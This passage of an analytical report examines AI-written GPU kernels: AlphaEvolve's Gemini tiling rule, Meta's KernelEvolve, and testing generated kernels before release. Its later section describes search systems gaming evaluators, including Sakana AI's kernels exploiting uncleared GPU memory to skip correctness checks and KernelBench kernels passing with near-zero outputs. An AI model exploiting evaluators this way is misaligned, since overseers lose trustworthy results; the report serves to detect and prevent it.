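The job-scheduling rule that Google deployed has the same property, because it only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found capable of running the job. In both cases AlphaEvolve controlled a choice among valid options, so the worst likely outcome was wasted computing time. This probably helps explain why Google deployed these two rules but apparently not the riskier edit to FlashAttention. The restriction also limits what such a search can find, because choosing tile sizes cannot produce a new algorithm.

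### What a 23% speedup and a 1% saving imply

The new rule sped up the kernel by an average of 23% over the expert-designed rule, and Novikov and colleagues report "a corresponding 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time".

The two numbers together reveal roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up, which Google has not published. By Amdahl's law, the fraction of total time saved is

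time saved = f · (1 − 1/s)

where f is the kernel's runtime share and s its speedup. If the kernel became 23% faster, then s = 1.23, the kernel's own running time fell by 18.7%, and f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If Google meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, f = 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. "Speedup" normally has the first meaning.

Rounding matters more than this ambiguity. A saving reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

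| Meaning of "23%" | Share if the saving was 0.5% | Share if it was 1% | Share if it was 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel runs 23% faster | 2.7% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Kernel takes 23% less time | 2.2% | 4.3% | 6.5% |

Even 8% is a low share for what Google calls a "vital kernel", given that matrix multiplications took 61% of BERT's running time. This is probably because Gemini's training uses many matrix-multiplication kernels, of which this was one. The low share also limits the gain from further work on the kernel. After the change, it takes about 4.4% of the shortened run, so a second 23% speedup would save only another 0.8%, and eliminating its running time entirely would save 4.4%.

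The calculation assumes that the average speedup of 23% also holds in training. If 23% is a plain average over shapes, it counts a rare shape as heavily as one that runs millions of times, and the speedup in a real training run could be higher or lower. TPUs can also exchange data while they compute, so if the kernel finishes early but the chip then waits for data, some of the time saved in the kernel doesn't shorten the run. In that case the kernel's share was larger than 5.3%.

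It is also unclear whether Google measured the 1% or calculated it, since the word "corresponding" fits either. Novikov and colleagues refer to measurements after deployment for the scheduling rule but mention none for the tiling rule. If engineers multiplied a known runtime share by the kernel's saving, the calculation above only recovers the share they started from. The tiling rule therefore counts as level 3 evidence, because level 4 requires a published measurement.

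### Months or weeks of engineering

Google gives two versions of how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saved. In the paper, the optimization took days of automated experimentation instead of "several months of dedicated engineering effort". In the announcement, published the same week, it took days instead of "weeks of expert effort". If "days" means three, then replacing three weeks of work (15 working days) is a fivefold gain, and replacing three months (about 60) is a twentyfold one.

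In both versions, the earlier figure is engineers' time and the later one is machine time, so the two aren't directly comparable. People still had to write the evaluator, set up the collection of shapes, arrange the TPU timings and review the result. The paper's acknowledgements list one person who led the Gemini kernel work, another who contributed significantly, two advisers and five reviewers. Two of the paper's main authors also worked on it. This much human involvement is unsurprising for a change to Google's most expensive training runs, but Google doesn't say how many hours people spent on it.

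*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts worked hard for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. A tiling rule should need much less preparation, because running time is an obvious goal and a wrong answer is nearly impossible. Google can also reuse much of the preparation. Its engineers can run the search again with the same evaluator for the next TPU, and one stated aim of the project was to speed up kernel design for new hardware. AlphaEvolve may therefore save little labour on the first kernel and much more on later ones.

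### What outsiders cannot check

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He is scathing about the publicity and doubts the importance of several of the mathematical results, but he finds the improvements to Google's own systems impressive. He says he can't evaluate these improvements in depth, partly because the area is outside his expertise and partly because Google has given too little information. He also asks how much human time, how much computing and how many attempts with different settings went into AlphaEvolve's results in general, including the failures.

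Google hasn't said which Gemini model benefited from the tiling rule, which generation of TPU it ran on, or how many candidates AlphaEvolve tried. It gives only an average speedup of 23%, with no spread, so the rule may have sped up every shape by about that much, or a few shapes by much more while slowing others down. The paper prints the scheduling rule in full, which is a few lines of arithmetic, but not the tiling rule. No one outside Google has reported checking either the 23% or the 1%.

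Of these gaps, the amount of compute the search used is probably the least worrying. A hypothetical training run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours, so a 1% saving is 240,000 chip-hours. If AlphaEvolve tried 5,000 rules and timed each for a full chip-hour, the search would use 5,000 chip-hours, about 2% of what one run saves. Running the language models would add to that, but the search would have to be extremely wasteful to use more compute than it saved.

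The 23% gain is rather weak evidence that AlphaEvolve outperforms kernel experts, because it depends on how good the experts' rule was. Novikov and colleagues compare the new rule with the expert-designed one, but not with the best tile size that autotuning could find for each shape. Both rules approximate that optimum without a search, so the old rule must have been at least 23% away from it on average. The experts may have done as well as people can, or they may have written the rule for an earlier chip or different shapes and not updated it. The gain is real in either case, since Google's researchers would otherwise have used the old rule. But an expert with a few free weeks and the same set of shapes might also have found much of it.

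Google may well have published its few successes and kept quiet about a long list of failures. That would matter for estimating how often AlphaEvolve works, but it matters less for whether this particular rule works. Google pays for Gemini's training and would have little reason to keep using a rule that slowed training down.

Researchers outside Google have tested the general method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another such system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. This is good evidence that evolutionary search with language models also works outside Google. But the tests used public problems, and nobody can repeat the Gemini experiment without Google's kernel,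 its input shapes and its old rule.

Romero (2025) gave the result its boldest interpretation two days after the announcement, declaring "the dawn of recursive AI" in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*. Google had encouraged this reading, since its paper's abstract says AlphaEvolve accelerated the training of the language model underlying AlphaEvolve itself. That description is fair if "the language model" means the Gemini family, but the Gemini 2.0 models that proposed the edits already existed, so most of the saving presumably went to their successors. Novikov and colleagues are more measured in their discussion section, calling the gains "moderate" and putting the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve "on the order of months". With each pass taking months and this kernel saving 1% on training, the process is far from a runaway one, although that saving can still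 be worth a lot of money.

### What Google has reported since

Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025. The announcement post, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), repeated the 23% kernel speedup and the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time without adding any information about them.

The most detailed later work, *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), used AlphaEvolve to write the rules a compiler uses to make decisions. As in the tiling project, the output is a short, readable rule that engineers can reuse on new inputs. But in Magellan the language model writes only the rule's logic, and a conventional autotuner sets the numerical thresholds. More than 65% of candidates were invalid when the model also had to choose the thresholds, compared with 13% when the autotuner set them.

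The main test was inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with the function's own code. Doing this well can make a program smaller. After a day and a half, Magellan had a rule that made one of Google's internal search programs 5.23% smaller than the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, did. The rule kept working as the software changed, with reductions of 5.75% to 5.95% on four monthly snapshots. Google hasn't published a similar test of whether the tiling rule keeps working over time, which would be useful because Gemini's shapes presumably change from model to model.

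The average reduction across more than ten production programs was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for a neural network Google already had for making the same decisions. The new rule improved on the network by about a quarter of a percentage point, and it is easier for people to read and maintain.

Making programs faster proved harder than making them smaller. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at a rule 2.4% slower than LLVM's, and one with Gemini 3 Pro failed to beat LLVM after about a week. Chen, Novikov and colleagues beat the baseline, by 0.61%, only after giving Gemini 3 Pro the best rule from the first search as its starting point. LLVM's inlining rule has had decades of work. Compared with that 0.61% gain, a 23% gain suggests that Gemini's old tiling rule had more room for improvement than mature software would.

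Magellan's most relevant work to Gemini was two preliminary experiments on Google's XLA compiler. In one, its rule for choosing among equivalent versions of a computation scored 7% better than hand-designed rules on a cost model. In the other, a week of search on how to divide a model among many TPUs produced results comparable to the top entries in a public contest. Neither experiment measured the training of a Gemini model, and the contest organizers were still working on integration with XLA.

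In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a review of AlphaEvolve's first year. They call the system "a core component" of Google's infrastructure and describe it as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also achieved a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. They credit AlphaEvolve with insights that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%, which is probably Magellan's 8.79%. If so, the baseline is LLVM's standard rule rather than the neural network that had already achieved almost as much.

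The review gives no new figure for a Gemini kernel, and the gains in training speed it reports are from customers. According to Google, Schrödinger, a company in computational materials and life sciences, used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while also improving the model's quality. Doubling the speed halves the training time, a saving fifty times Gemini's 1%, but Klarna's gain can't have come from the same kind of change. By Amdahl's law, a change that doubles the speed of a whole training run has to affect at least half of the running time, so speeding up one kernel that takes 5% of that time can't be enough. The improvement in quality also suggests a different kind of change, because a faster kernel that performs the same operation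 leaves the model essentially as good as it was. AlphaEvolve probably altered the model's design or its training procedure. Google gives no baseline, and Klarna's code may have had far more room for improvement than Gemini's.

Google has since made larger claims about AI's role in its research. In September 2026, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in a podcast that the company was beginning to see a loop in which AI systems help to build better ones. The Romanian site Playtech, reporting this in *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, still used the 23% and 1% figures from 2025 to illustrate AlphaEvolve's effect on training. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August and had been one of the reviewers of the original kernel work, attributed the faster pace of Gemini's development to advances in recursive self-improvement,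 according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) adds that AI agents now directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments, although no fully automatic process yet produces the next model. If that is right, Google now uses AI in its own research for much more than choosing tile sizes. But neither account includes a kernel speedup or a saving in training time, and the figures from May 2025 appear to be the only ones Google has published for a Gemini training kernel.

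## Meta's generated kernels for advertising models, and the choice of baseline

Meta has reported much larger production gains from AI-written kernels than Google's 1% saving on Gemini. In an April 2026 engineering post, Meta credits its kernel-writing system, KernelEvolve, with over 60% more inference throughput (work done per second) for its Andromeda advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs. It also claims over 25% more training throughput for an advertising model on MTIA, Meta's own chip, and says the system does in hours what took experts weeks. With a 60% gain in throughput, the same traffic needs 37.5% fewer GPUs, and with a 25% gain, a training run takes 20% less time.

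*KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the system, reports kernel speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch. The 60% figure uses a different baseline, so the two figures measure different things.

### Why Meta needs so many kernels

Meta ranks ads in stages. Light models narrow millions of candidates to thousands, and heavier models score the few hundred that remain. Liao and colleagues count more than 1,500 ranking models, which run on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on MTIA. Vendor libraries cover common operations such as matrix multiplication, but the models also use over 200 preprocessing operators, which turn raw data such as page IDs into numbers a network can process.

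Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one operator for one platform. Even at two weeks per operator per platform, one person would need 23 years to optimize 200 operators for chips from three makers, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) makes this harder. In *Expanding Meta's Custom Silicon to Power Our AI Workloads*, Meta (2026) says it uses hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for inference. It has also deployed or scheduled four new generations for 2026 and 2027. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triton for MTIA* how the chip differs from a GPU. A GPU runs many threads that each handle individual numbers, and its hardware switches between them to hide delays. On MTIA, small processor cores send commands to specialized units that work on whole blocks of data, and the software has to manage the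 on-chip memory and the order of commands.

Some operators have no MTIA kernel, and one missing preprocessing operator can prevent a model from running entirely on the chip. The CPUs inside the accelerator servers are too weak to do the preprocessing, so Meta has to run it on separate CPU machines, which adds a trip across the network. Liao and colleagues found that the median request to one production model with this arrangement took 58 milliseconds, including about 42 for the call to MTIA, 4 for the preprocessing itself and 12 for the extra network trip. A kernel that moved the preprocessing onto MTIA could therefore save about 12 milliseconds even if it ran no faster than the CPU version, whereas faster preprocessing on the CPU machines could save at most about 4.

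### How KernelEvolve searches

An engineer gives KernelEvolve an operator, a target chip and a performance goal. The system then builds a graph in which each node is a version of the kernel and each edge is a change that turned one version into another. It writes mostly in Triton, a Python-like language for kernels that compiles for all three makers' chips. Each version gets a score:

F = running time of compiled PyTorch / running time of the generated kernel

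A version that fails to compile, crashes or gives wrong results scores zero. For a given input, the score's numerator comes from the baseline and is the same for every version, so a weak baseline raises all the scores by the same factor. This doesn't change which version wins, so the choice of baseline matters only when people quote the score.

To decide which version to improve next, the search can always take the highest-scoring one, select from a varied population as AlphaEvolve does, or use Monte Carlo tree search, which also tries little-explored branches. According to Meta, the search can base a new version on its parent's history, on its siblings, or, when it is stuck, on neither.

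A language model then writes the new version. Liao and colleagues list Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own models as options. Many earlier systems used one fixed prompt for debugging and another for improving speed, but KernelEvolve assembles a new prompt at every step. One agent reads the latest test results and diagnoses the problem, and another looks up relevant pages in a collection of more than 100 hardware documents. If a kernel on an H100 is waiting for memory, for example, the second agent fetches the documents on that chip's memory-transfer unit.

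This retrieval matters most for MTIA, because public training data contains almost nothing about the proprietary chip. Without the documents, the models write Triton as if for a GPU, and the code fails to compile or gives wrong answers. The documents also let the models use MTIA's special features, such as lookup tables for common functions and direct transfers between neighbouring processors. Liao and colleagues don't report how much worse the search does without the documents.

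Another team at Meta, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025), found in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* that chip documentation tends to lag behind the rest of the software. Their system, TritorX, instead lets the model work out MTIA's rules from compiler errors and crash reports.

KernelEvolve's evaluator checks each version for correctness and times it on the target chip. It also runs profilers, which show where the time goes, and adds their readings to the next prompt. These readings can show that a kernel is short of registers or that a matrix unit is idle, whereas a timing alone would show only that the kernel is slow. Meta's post describes the correctness check as "bitwise", but the paper describes a tolerance, which is normal practice.

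The search ends when it meets the performance goal, reaches its limit on time or versions, or stops making progress. Liao and colleagues tested it on simple operators for 50 steps. The first ten steps produced independent drafts, and the rest used feedback. Feedback raised the score for the cosine function from 2.8 to 3.05 and the score for addition from 0.64 to 0.70, so the best addition kernel was still slower than PyTorch's. The system stores everything it tries, and a later search for a similar operator can start from an old solution.

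### One convolution kernel and two baselines

One of Meta's models processes a user's recent activity with one-dimensional convolutions, which slide a short window along a sequence and combine the values inside it. A typical production input has 2,048 sequences of 200 positions, with 96 values (channels) per position, and the output also has 96 channels per position. The input takes up 79 megabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers.

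PyTorch's function for this, conv1d, launches five kernels on an H100. The first two rearrange the input and the weights into cuDNN's preferred layout. The third is cuDNN's convolution, the fourth changes the output back to the original layout, and the fifth adds a constant to each channel. Engineers commonly work around this by treating the sequence as a two-dimensional image and calling conv2d, which launches four kernels. KernelEvolve's version uses only two, one to pack the weights and one to do the whole convolution in the original layout.

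| Sequences × channels in × channels out × length | conv1d (ms) | conv2d (ms) | Generated (ms) | Speedup over conv1d | Speedup over conv2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 96 × 96 × 200 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| 2,048 × 96 × 96 × 200 | 0.342 | 0.241 | 0.149 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1,024 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1,024 | 0.715 | 0.554 | 1.128 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

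The first two rows are production shapes, and the last two are shapes that KernelEvolve did not tune for. On the main production shape, the generated kernel is 2.30 times as fast as conv1d and 1.62 times as fast as the workaround. Someone who now calls conv1d would get the full 2.30 times speedup by switching, but the workaround would give them 1.42 times without a new kernel, so only the remaining factor of 1.62 comes from the generated code.

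In the profiler's trace, KernelEvolve's convolution kernel took about twice as long as cuDNN's, and it finished about 10% ahead of conv2d overall only because it skipped the layout conversions. Liao and colleagues warn that profiling distorts these times. If an engineer could keep the data in cuDNN's layout from one layer to the next, most of the conversions might disappear. That would be a harder baseline, and the paper doesn't include it.

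The search ran for 300 steps. Its early drafts took about half a millisecond, slower than either PyTorch version, so most of the improvement came from revising them in response to feedback.

Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other chips and found speedups over conv2d of 1.35 times on NVIDIA's older A100, 1.25 and 1.06 times on two AMD chips, and 4.71 times on MTIA v3. They attribute the large MTIA speedup to the chip's less mature libraries. A large speedup can therefore reflect the state of a chip's software more than the ability of the system that wrote the kernel.

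### What "up to 17 times" measures

The 17-fold speedup is for one operator on MTIA, the backward pass of a normalization step called RMSNorm. The overview chart that reports it uses PyTorch as the baseline and gives no input shapes or running times. The speedup suggests that PyTorch's default code for this operator was very slow on MTIA, but it is little evidence of how KernelEvolve compares with Meta's own kernel experts.

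Those experts have left much less room for improvement on the central operations. Zhu and colleagues report that matrix multiplications hand-written in Triton reach over 80% of MTIA's theoretical limit, about the same as expert-tuned C++, so no replacement could run more than 1.25 times as fast.

Two of the paper's other headline speedups shrink on closer inspection, because the inputs matter as well as the baseline.

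- The chart gives 2.5 times for a feed-forward block in InterFormer, an ad-ranking model. Speedups that large occurred at batch sizes of 256 or less. Production uses batches of 1,024, where the gain over compiled PyTorch was 1.2 to 1.4 times.

- It gives 9.8 times for an operator that shortens users' event histories. That test had histories of 200 events and a limit of 200, so there was nothing to cut. Such inputs may be common in practice, but when the operator had to shorten histories with several features, the gain was 1.4 to 2.0 times. The baseline was also a loop that handled one feature at a time.

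| Reported gain | Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 times | PyTorch on MTIA, one operator | How slow was the default code? |
| 2.30 times | conv1d on an H100 | What does a user of the default function gain? |
| 1.62 times | conv2d on an H100, through cuDNN | Does the new kernel beat the usual workaround? |
| Over 60% | Andromeda with compiled code and vendor libraries | How much more traffic can the same GPUs serve? |

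The 60% improvement is the most impressive of these, although it looks the smallest, because it applies to a whole model that Meta says already used PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries. By Amdahl's law, if nothing else changed, the replaced kernels must have taken up at least 37.5% of the original running time. If the new kernels were only 1.62 times as fast as the old ones, like the convolution, the old ones must have taken up 98% of it. Andromeda therefore probably contained some large operations that the compiler and libraries handled badly.

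Meta doesn't state a baseline for the 25% gain on MTIA, and the baseline could matter a lot there. Zhu and colleagues used an ordinary compiler, with no language model, to generate kernels for training a recommendation model on MTIA. These kernels were 31% faster than the handwritten ones, though the gain for the whole model was only 4%. If Meta measured the 25% against a model that didn't use such a compiler, part of the gain may have been available without AI.

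### Supplying kernels that are missing

A speedup means less when the baseline had no proper kernel. One of Meta's preprocessing operators, MapId, looks up each ID in a sorted table and returns its position, or zero if the ID is unknown. On the older MTIA v2i chip, five of the basic operations MapId needs have no kernel, so PyTorch sends those steps to the CPU and waits for the results. KernelEvolve wrote a single kernel that does the whole lookup on the chip.

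For 10,000 IDs and a table of 10,000 entries, PyTorch took 1.69 milliseconds on MTIA v2i and the generated kernel took 0.52, a speedup of 3.2 times. On MTIA v3, which supports more of the basic operations, the times were 0.063 and 0.048 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.3 times. PyTorch ran 27 times as fast on v3 as on v2i, compared with 11 times for the generated kernel. Much of the 3.2-times speedup on v2i therefore came from gaps in PyTorch's support for that chip.

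The 3.2 figure also doesn't include the main benefit, which is that a model may no longer need separate CPU machines. Where no kernel existed before, the first thing to check is whether the new one is correct for every input it may receive.

TritorX addresses only this problem, not speed. It gives the model PyTorch's description of an operator and three worked examples, and allows up to three attempts of 15 model calls each. A checking program rejects code that "cheats" by calling an existing PyTorch function. Hammond and colleagues tried 568 operators, and for 481 of them (84.7%) they got kernels that passed every test. The suite has over 20,000 tests in total. The 568 operators exclude some kinds, such as those that generate random numbers.

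KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 160 operators it tried, on each of three platforms. This doesn't show that it is more reliable than TritorX, because Liao and colleagues tested KernelEvolve on operators they call relatively simple, while Hammond and colleagues tried TritorX on most of PyTorch's test suite. KernelEvolve also solved all 250 KernelBench tasks. Liao and colleagues claim only that these kernels are correct, but Meta says in its post that they were also all faster than PyTorch's.

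Conventional engineering also fills many of the gaps. Zhu and colleagues built the compiler that lets Triton run on MTIA, and 11 of the 16 GPU kernels they tried with it worked well enough without changes. KernelEvolve depends on this compiler for its MTIA kernels, so people did the groundwork for the new chip.

### What outsiders cannot check

Meta's claims are level 3 evidence, and fairly specific for that level. The company names the advertising model, the make of GPU and the kind of baseline, and says that KernelEvolve optimizes code behind trillions of inference requests a day. The paper also describes a sensible precaution for deployment, which is to use the generated kernel only for input shapes where it is faster and fall back to PyTorch or a vendor library for the rest.

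But Meta hasn't said which of Andromeda's kernels changed, how many there were, what share of the running time they took or which GPU they ran on. It lists the 60% under "production speedups" without saying whether it comes from live traffic or a benchmark. Larger batches raise throughput but make users wait longer, so a throughput gain can also depend on how long each request is allowed to take. Meta doesn't say whether it held that limit constant. The paper doesn't answer these questions, since its detailed cases come from other models.

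Liao and colleagues publish the generated convolution kernel, both baselines and the timing scripts, so anyone with an H100 can repeat the test. Outsiders can't check the MTIA results because only Meta has the chips.

Like Google's claim, Meta's claim of reducing weeks to hours compares an expert's working time with a machine's running time and leaves out the time people spend on preparation, which for Meta includes writing the hardware documents. Meta describes no trial in which an expert and KernelEvolve worked on the same kernel. Liao and colleagues leave measuring the language models' token use per kernel to future work, so how much computing each kernel takes is also unknown.

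### Why language models may gain less

Advertising models use many small, unusual operators that chip vendors have little reason to tune. Language models spend more of their time on a few large operations, mainly matrix multiplication and attention, which many experts have optimized for years. After a week of search, NVIDIA's AVO agent beat the best attention kernels by an average of at most about 3%.

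Liao and colleagues' own results support this. Their convolution kernel became slower than cuDNN when the number of channels rose from 96 to 256, and was half as fast at 768. Another generated kernel, for an ad-ranking model called Wukong, fuses two matrix multiplications. It was two to four times as fast as compiled PyTorch for up to 64 input features, but the speedup nearly disappeared with larger inputs, which have to be split into more tiles. The matrices in large language models are usually much bigger than these.

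The paper reports a 4.6-times speedup for attention in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. The chart's label, "vanilla attention", suggests that the baseline was a plain PyTorch version rather than FlashAttention, so users of FlashAttention may already have most of this gain.

Meta may run into the same limit with its own ad models. Its newest ranking models include transformers that need about 80 billion operations per request, compared with 0.2 to 2 billion for its usual late-stage models. As more of the work moves into large matrix multiplications and attention, another 60% improvement will probably be harder to achieve.

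## Testing and releasing generated kernels for language-model serving

When AlphaEvolve chose tile sizes for Gemini's training, a bad choice would probably only have wasted time. A kernel written from scratch can also return wrong numbers, and skipping part of the computation usually makes it faster. An automated search for speed is therefore likely to select incorrect kernels if its evaluator misses the errors. Companies that serve language models have to catch these errors before release, because a wrong kernel can spoil a model's answers without causing a crash.

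### How wrong kernels got high scores

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to turn PyTorch operations into kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations and published thousands of the kernels. People outside the company soon ran some of them and found that one with a claimed speedup of around 150 times took about three times as long as PyTorch.

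Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluator, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the correctness check. It apologized, tightened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper. Such exploits are possible because a GPU doesn't normally clear memory between uses. If an evaluator computes the right answer, releases the memory holding it, and then gives the same memory to the generated kernel for its output, a kernel that does nothing will appear to have produced the right answer almost instantly.

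KernelBench had a different flaw. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested several language models on 60 of the benchmark's single-operation tasks, using A100 GPUs. On one task, a softmax over a table with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, a generated kernel scored a 283-fold speedup even though it wrote only 0.3% of its output.

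The kernel passed because of the tolerance. KernelBench's rule has the same form as FlashInfer-Bench's, with both constants set to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. Each row of a softmax sums to one, so with 393,216 columns the average correct value is about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the absolute limit. An output of all zeros therefore counts as correct. Zeros would pass on 4 of the 60 tasks at 16-bit precision and on 2 at 32-bit precision, where the constants are 0.0001.

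Agarwal and colleagues investigated the result only because a speedup of 283 times is physically impossible for a memory-bound operation. The table holds 1.6 billion numbers, or 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A correct kernel has to read all of it and write a result of the same size, which takes at least 3 milliseconds at the A100's top memory speed of 2 terabytes per second. For a speedup of 283 times, the PyTorch baseline would have to take nearly a second, far longer than it does.

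Another kernel for the same task had a less extreme error that was harder to spot. It applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 columns instead of to the whole row, so each row summed to 384, the number of blocks, instead of one. The individual values were still far below 0.01, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 1.741 times, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days.

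They propose checks that depend on the size of the correct output. The main one is the relative error

‖y − y_ref‖ / ‖y_ref‖ < 0.02

where y is the kernel's output, y_ref is the reference output and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared elements. An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are.

| Check | Softmax in blocks (1.741 times) | 0.3% of output written (283 times) |
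|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's tolerance | Passes | Passes |
| Search for forbidden library calls | Passes | Passes |
| Relative error below 0.02 | Fails, at roughly 380 | Fails, at about 1 |
| Rows sum to one | Fails, at 384 | Fails, at 0.0026 |
| Share of output written | Probably passes | Fails |

Agarwal and colleagues say that any one of the last three checks catches both kernels. This seems wrong for the last check, because a row can sum to exactly 384 only if the kernel filled in all 384 blocks.

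Although they call these kernels exploits, there is no sign that the model was trying to cheat. It generated them with no reward for speed. But developers could easily use KernelBench scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which would favour such kernels.

A correct kernel can also score high because the baseline is weak. NVIDIA's matrix units process TF32, a reduced-precision format, much faster than full 32-bit numbers. PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplications, so a generated kernel that uses it can beat PyTorch just by rounding its inputs. *KernelBench-Verified*, the 2026 re-examination of the benchmark, enables TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. It also tests each kernel on four hidden distributions of input values.

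With these changes, the best model's geometric-mean speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI. At 0.88, its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch's. The test covered seven models on an H200 GPU and kept the best of five attempts. The models got no feedback from compilers or profilers, so the test doesn't rule out better results from systems such as CUDA Agent, which revise their kernels over many rounds.

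### What to check before a kernel ships

These failures suggest most of what a company should test. It should test shapes not used in the search, because mistakes often occur at the edges of tiles. When Xing and colleagues examined 32 incorrect kernels from 2025 models, 30 had failed to compile, which any evaluator detects. The numerical errors among the other two came mainly from faulty padding on large inputs, so a test that used only small inputs would have missed them.

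Input values matter as well as shapes. A softmax kernel that doesn't subtract each row's largest score does less work and gives the same answer as one that does for the small random numbers most tests use. But e^x exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number once x passes about 88, so a single large score in real use would make the whole row's output wrong.

The right tolerance depends on the operation. For kernels that compute in 8-bit numbers, where rounding errors are large, Xing and colleagues require only a certain share of the elements, for instance 95%, to fall within the usual limits. This is practical, but on its own the rule would accept a kernel that got the remaining 5% badly wrong, perhaps by skipping the last few rows. Kernels that pick a model's next token at random need another kind of test, because two correct runs can give different tokens. The evaluator runs such a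 kernel many times and computes

distance = ½ · Σ |f_i − q_i|

where q_i is the correct probability of token i and f_i is how often the kernel chose it. If the kernel never picks a token that should come up 2% of the time, the distance is at least 0.02. The kernel also fails if it ever picks a token that the sampling settings exclude.

Sometimes the evaluator can compare programs directly. Diario TI describes how NVIDIA used agents to translate 24 kernels from a Python-based language into a Rust-based one. Both languages compile through the same intermediate representation, so NVIDIA could check whether the two versions had the same structure, as well as running functional tests. Comparing structure works for translation, where the new kernel is meant to do the same thing in the same way, but it is much less useful for optimization, which deliberately changes the structure.

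Memory use is easy to overlook, but a faster kernel that needs more memory could lower the number of requests a GPU can handle at once. In *KernelBench-Verified*, 28% of the best model's correct kernels raised peak memory use. A serving system fills its spare memory with the keys and values of every token in the conversations it is handling. For Llama-3.1-8B, these take up 128 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a kernel that needs an extra gigabyte of working space leaves room for about 8,000 fewer tokens.

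Timings need repeating because single measurements tend to make the new kernel look faster than it is. Agarwal and colleagues ran each kernel 100 times, after five warm-up runs and with the cache cleared, and withdrew three claimed speedups as a result. Correctness tests need repeating too. If threads sometimes read memory in the wrong order, a kernel might fail in one run out of 10,000, and 100 test runs would miss the fault 99% of the time. It takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. This much testing is reasonable for serving, because a model with 32 layers that runs the kernel once per layer would hit such a fault about once every 300 tokens.

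Evaluators also reject good kernels. Agarwal and colleagues found ten mistakes in their own measurements, including two that had hidden real speedups. In one case, the reference and generated convolution kernels had received different random weights, so correct kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. In another, a custom timing loop let the GPU idle between runs, which slowed its clock and led them to retract a valid result. Running a hand-written kernel already known to be good through the whole process takes little effort, and it exposed four of the ten mistakes.

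The last test before release is to run the whole model with the new kernel. In March 2026, developers of the serving program SGLang added a kernel that selects 10 of a model's 512 expert subnetworks for each token. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, differed by no more than 0.001 from the old version. Nothing indicates that AI wrote this kernel, but the same test works for generated ones.

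GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a difference of 0.001 in accuracy is about one problem. The test would catch a kernel that badly damages the model, but a loss of half a percentage point, about seven problems, would be hard to tell from chance. It also uses short prompts, so it can't rule out a fault that appears only after 100,000 tokens. A company should therefore add tests that resemble its customers' longest and most unusual requests.

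### How FlashInfer-Bench records workloads and swaps kernels

FlashInfer-Bench aims to take its tests from real serving and to make the winning kernels easy to install. It keeps four kinds of records. A definition describes the operation and includes a plain PyTorch version that defines the correct output. A workload is one set of inputs, a solution is a proposed kernel, and an evaluation links the other three to a measured result on particular hardware.

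To collect workloads, Xing and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and recorded the inputs that reached each kernel. They saved the actual values of inputs where these affect speed or correctness, as in sampling. For other inputs, they saved only the shapes and filled them with random numbers. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,600 workloads for 41 kernel definitions.

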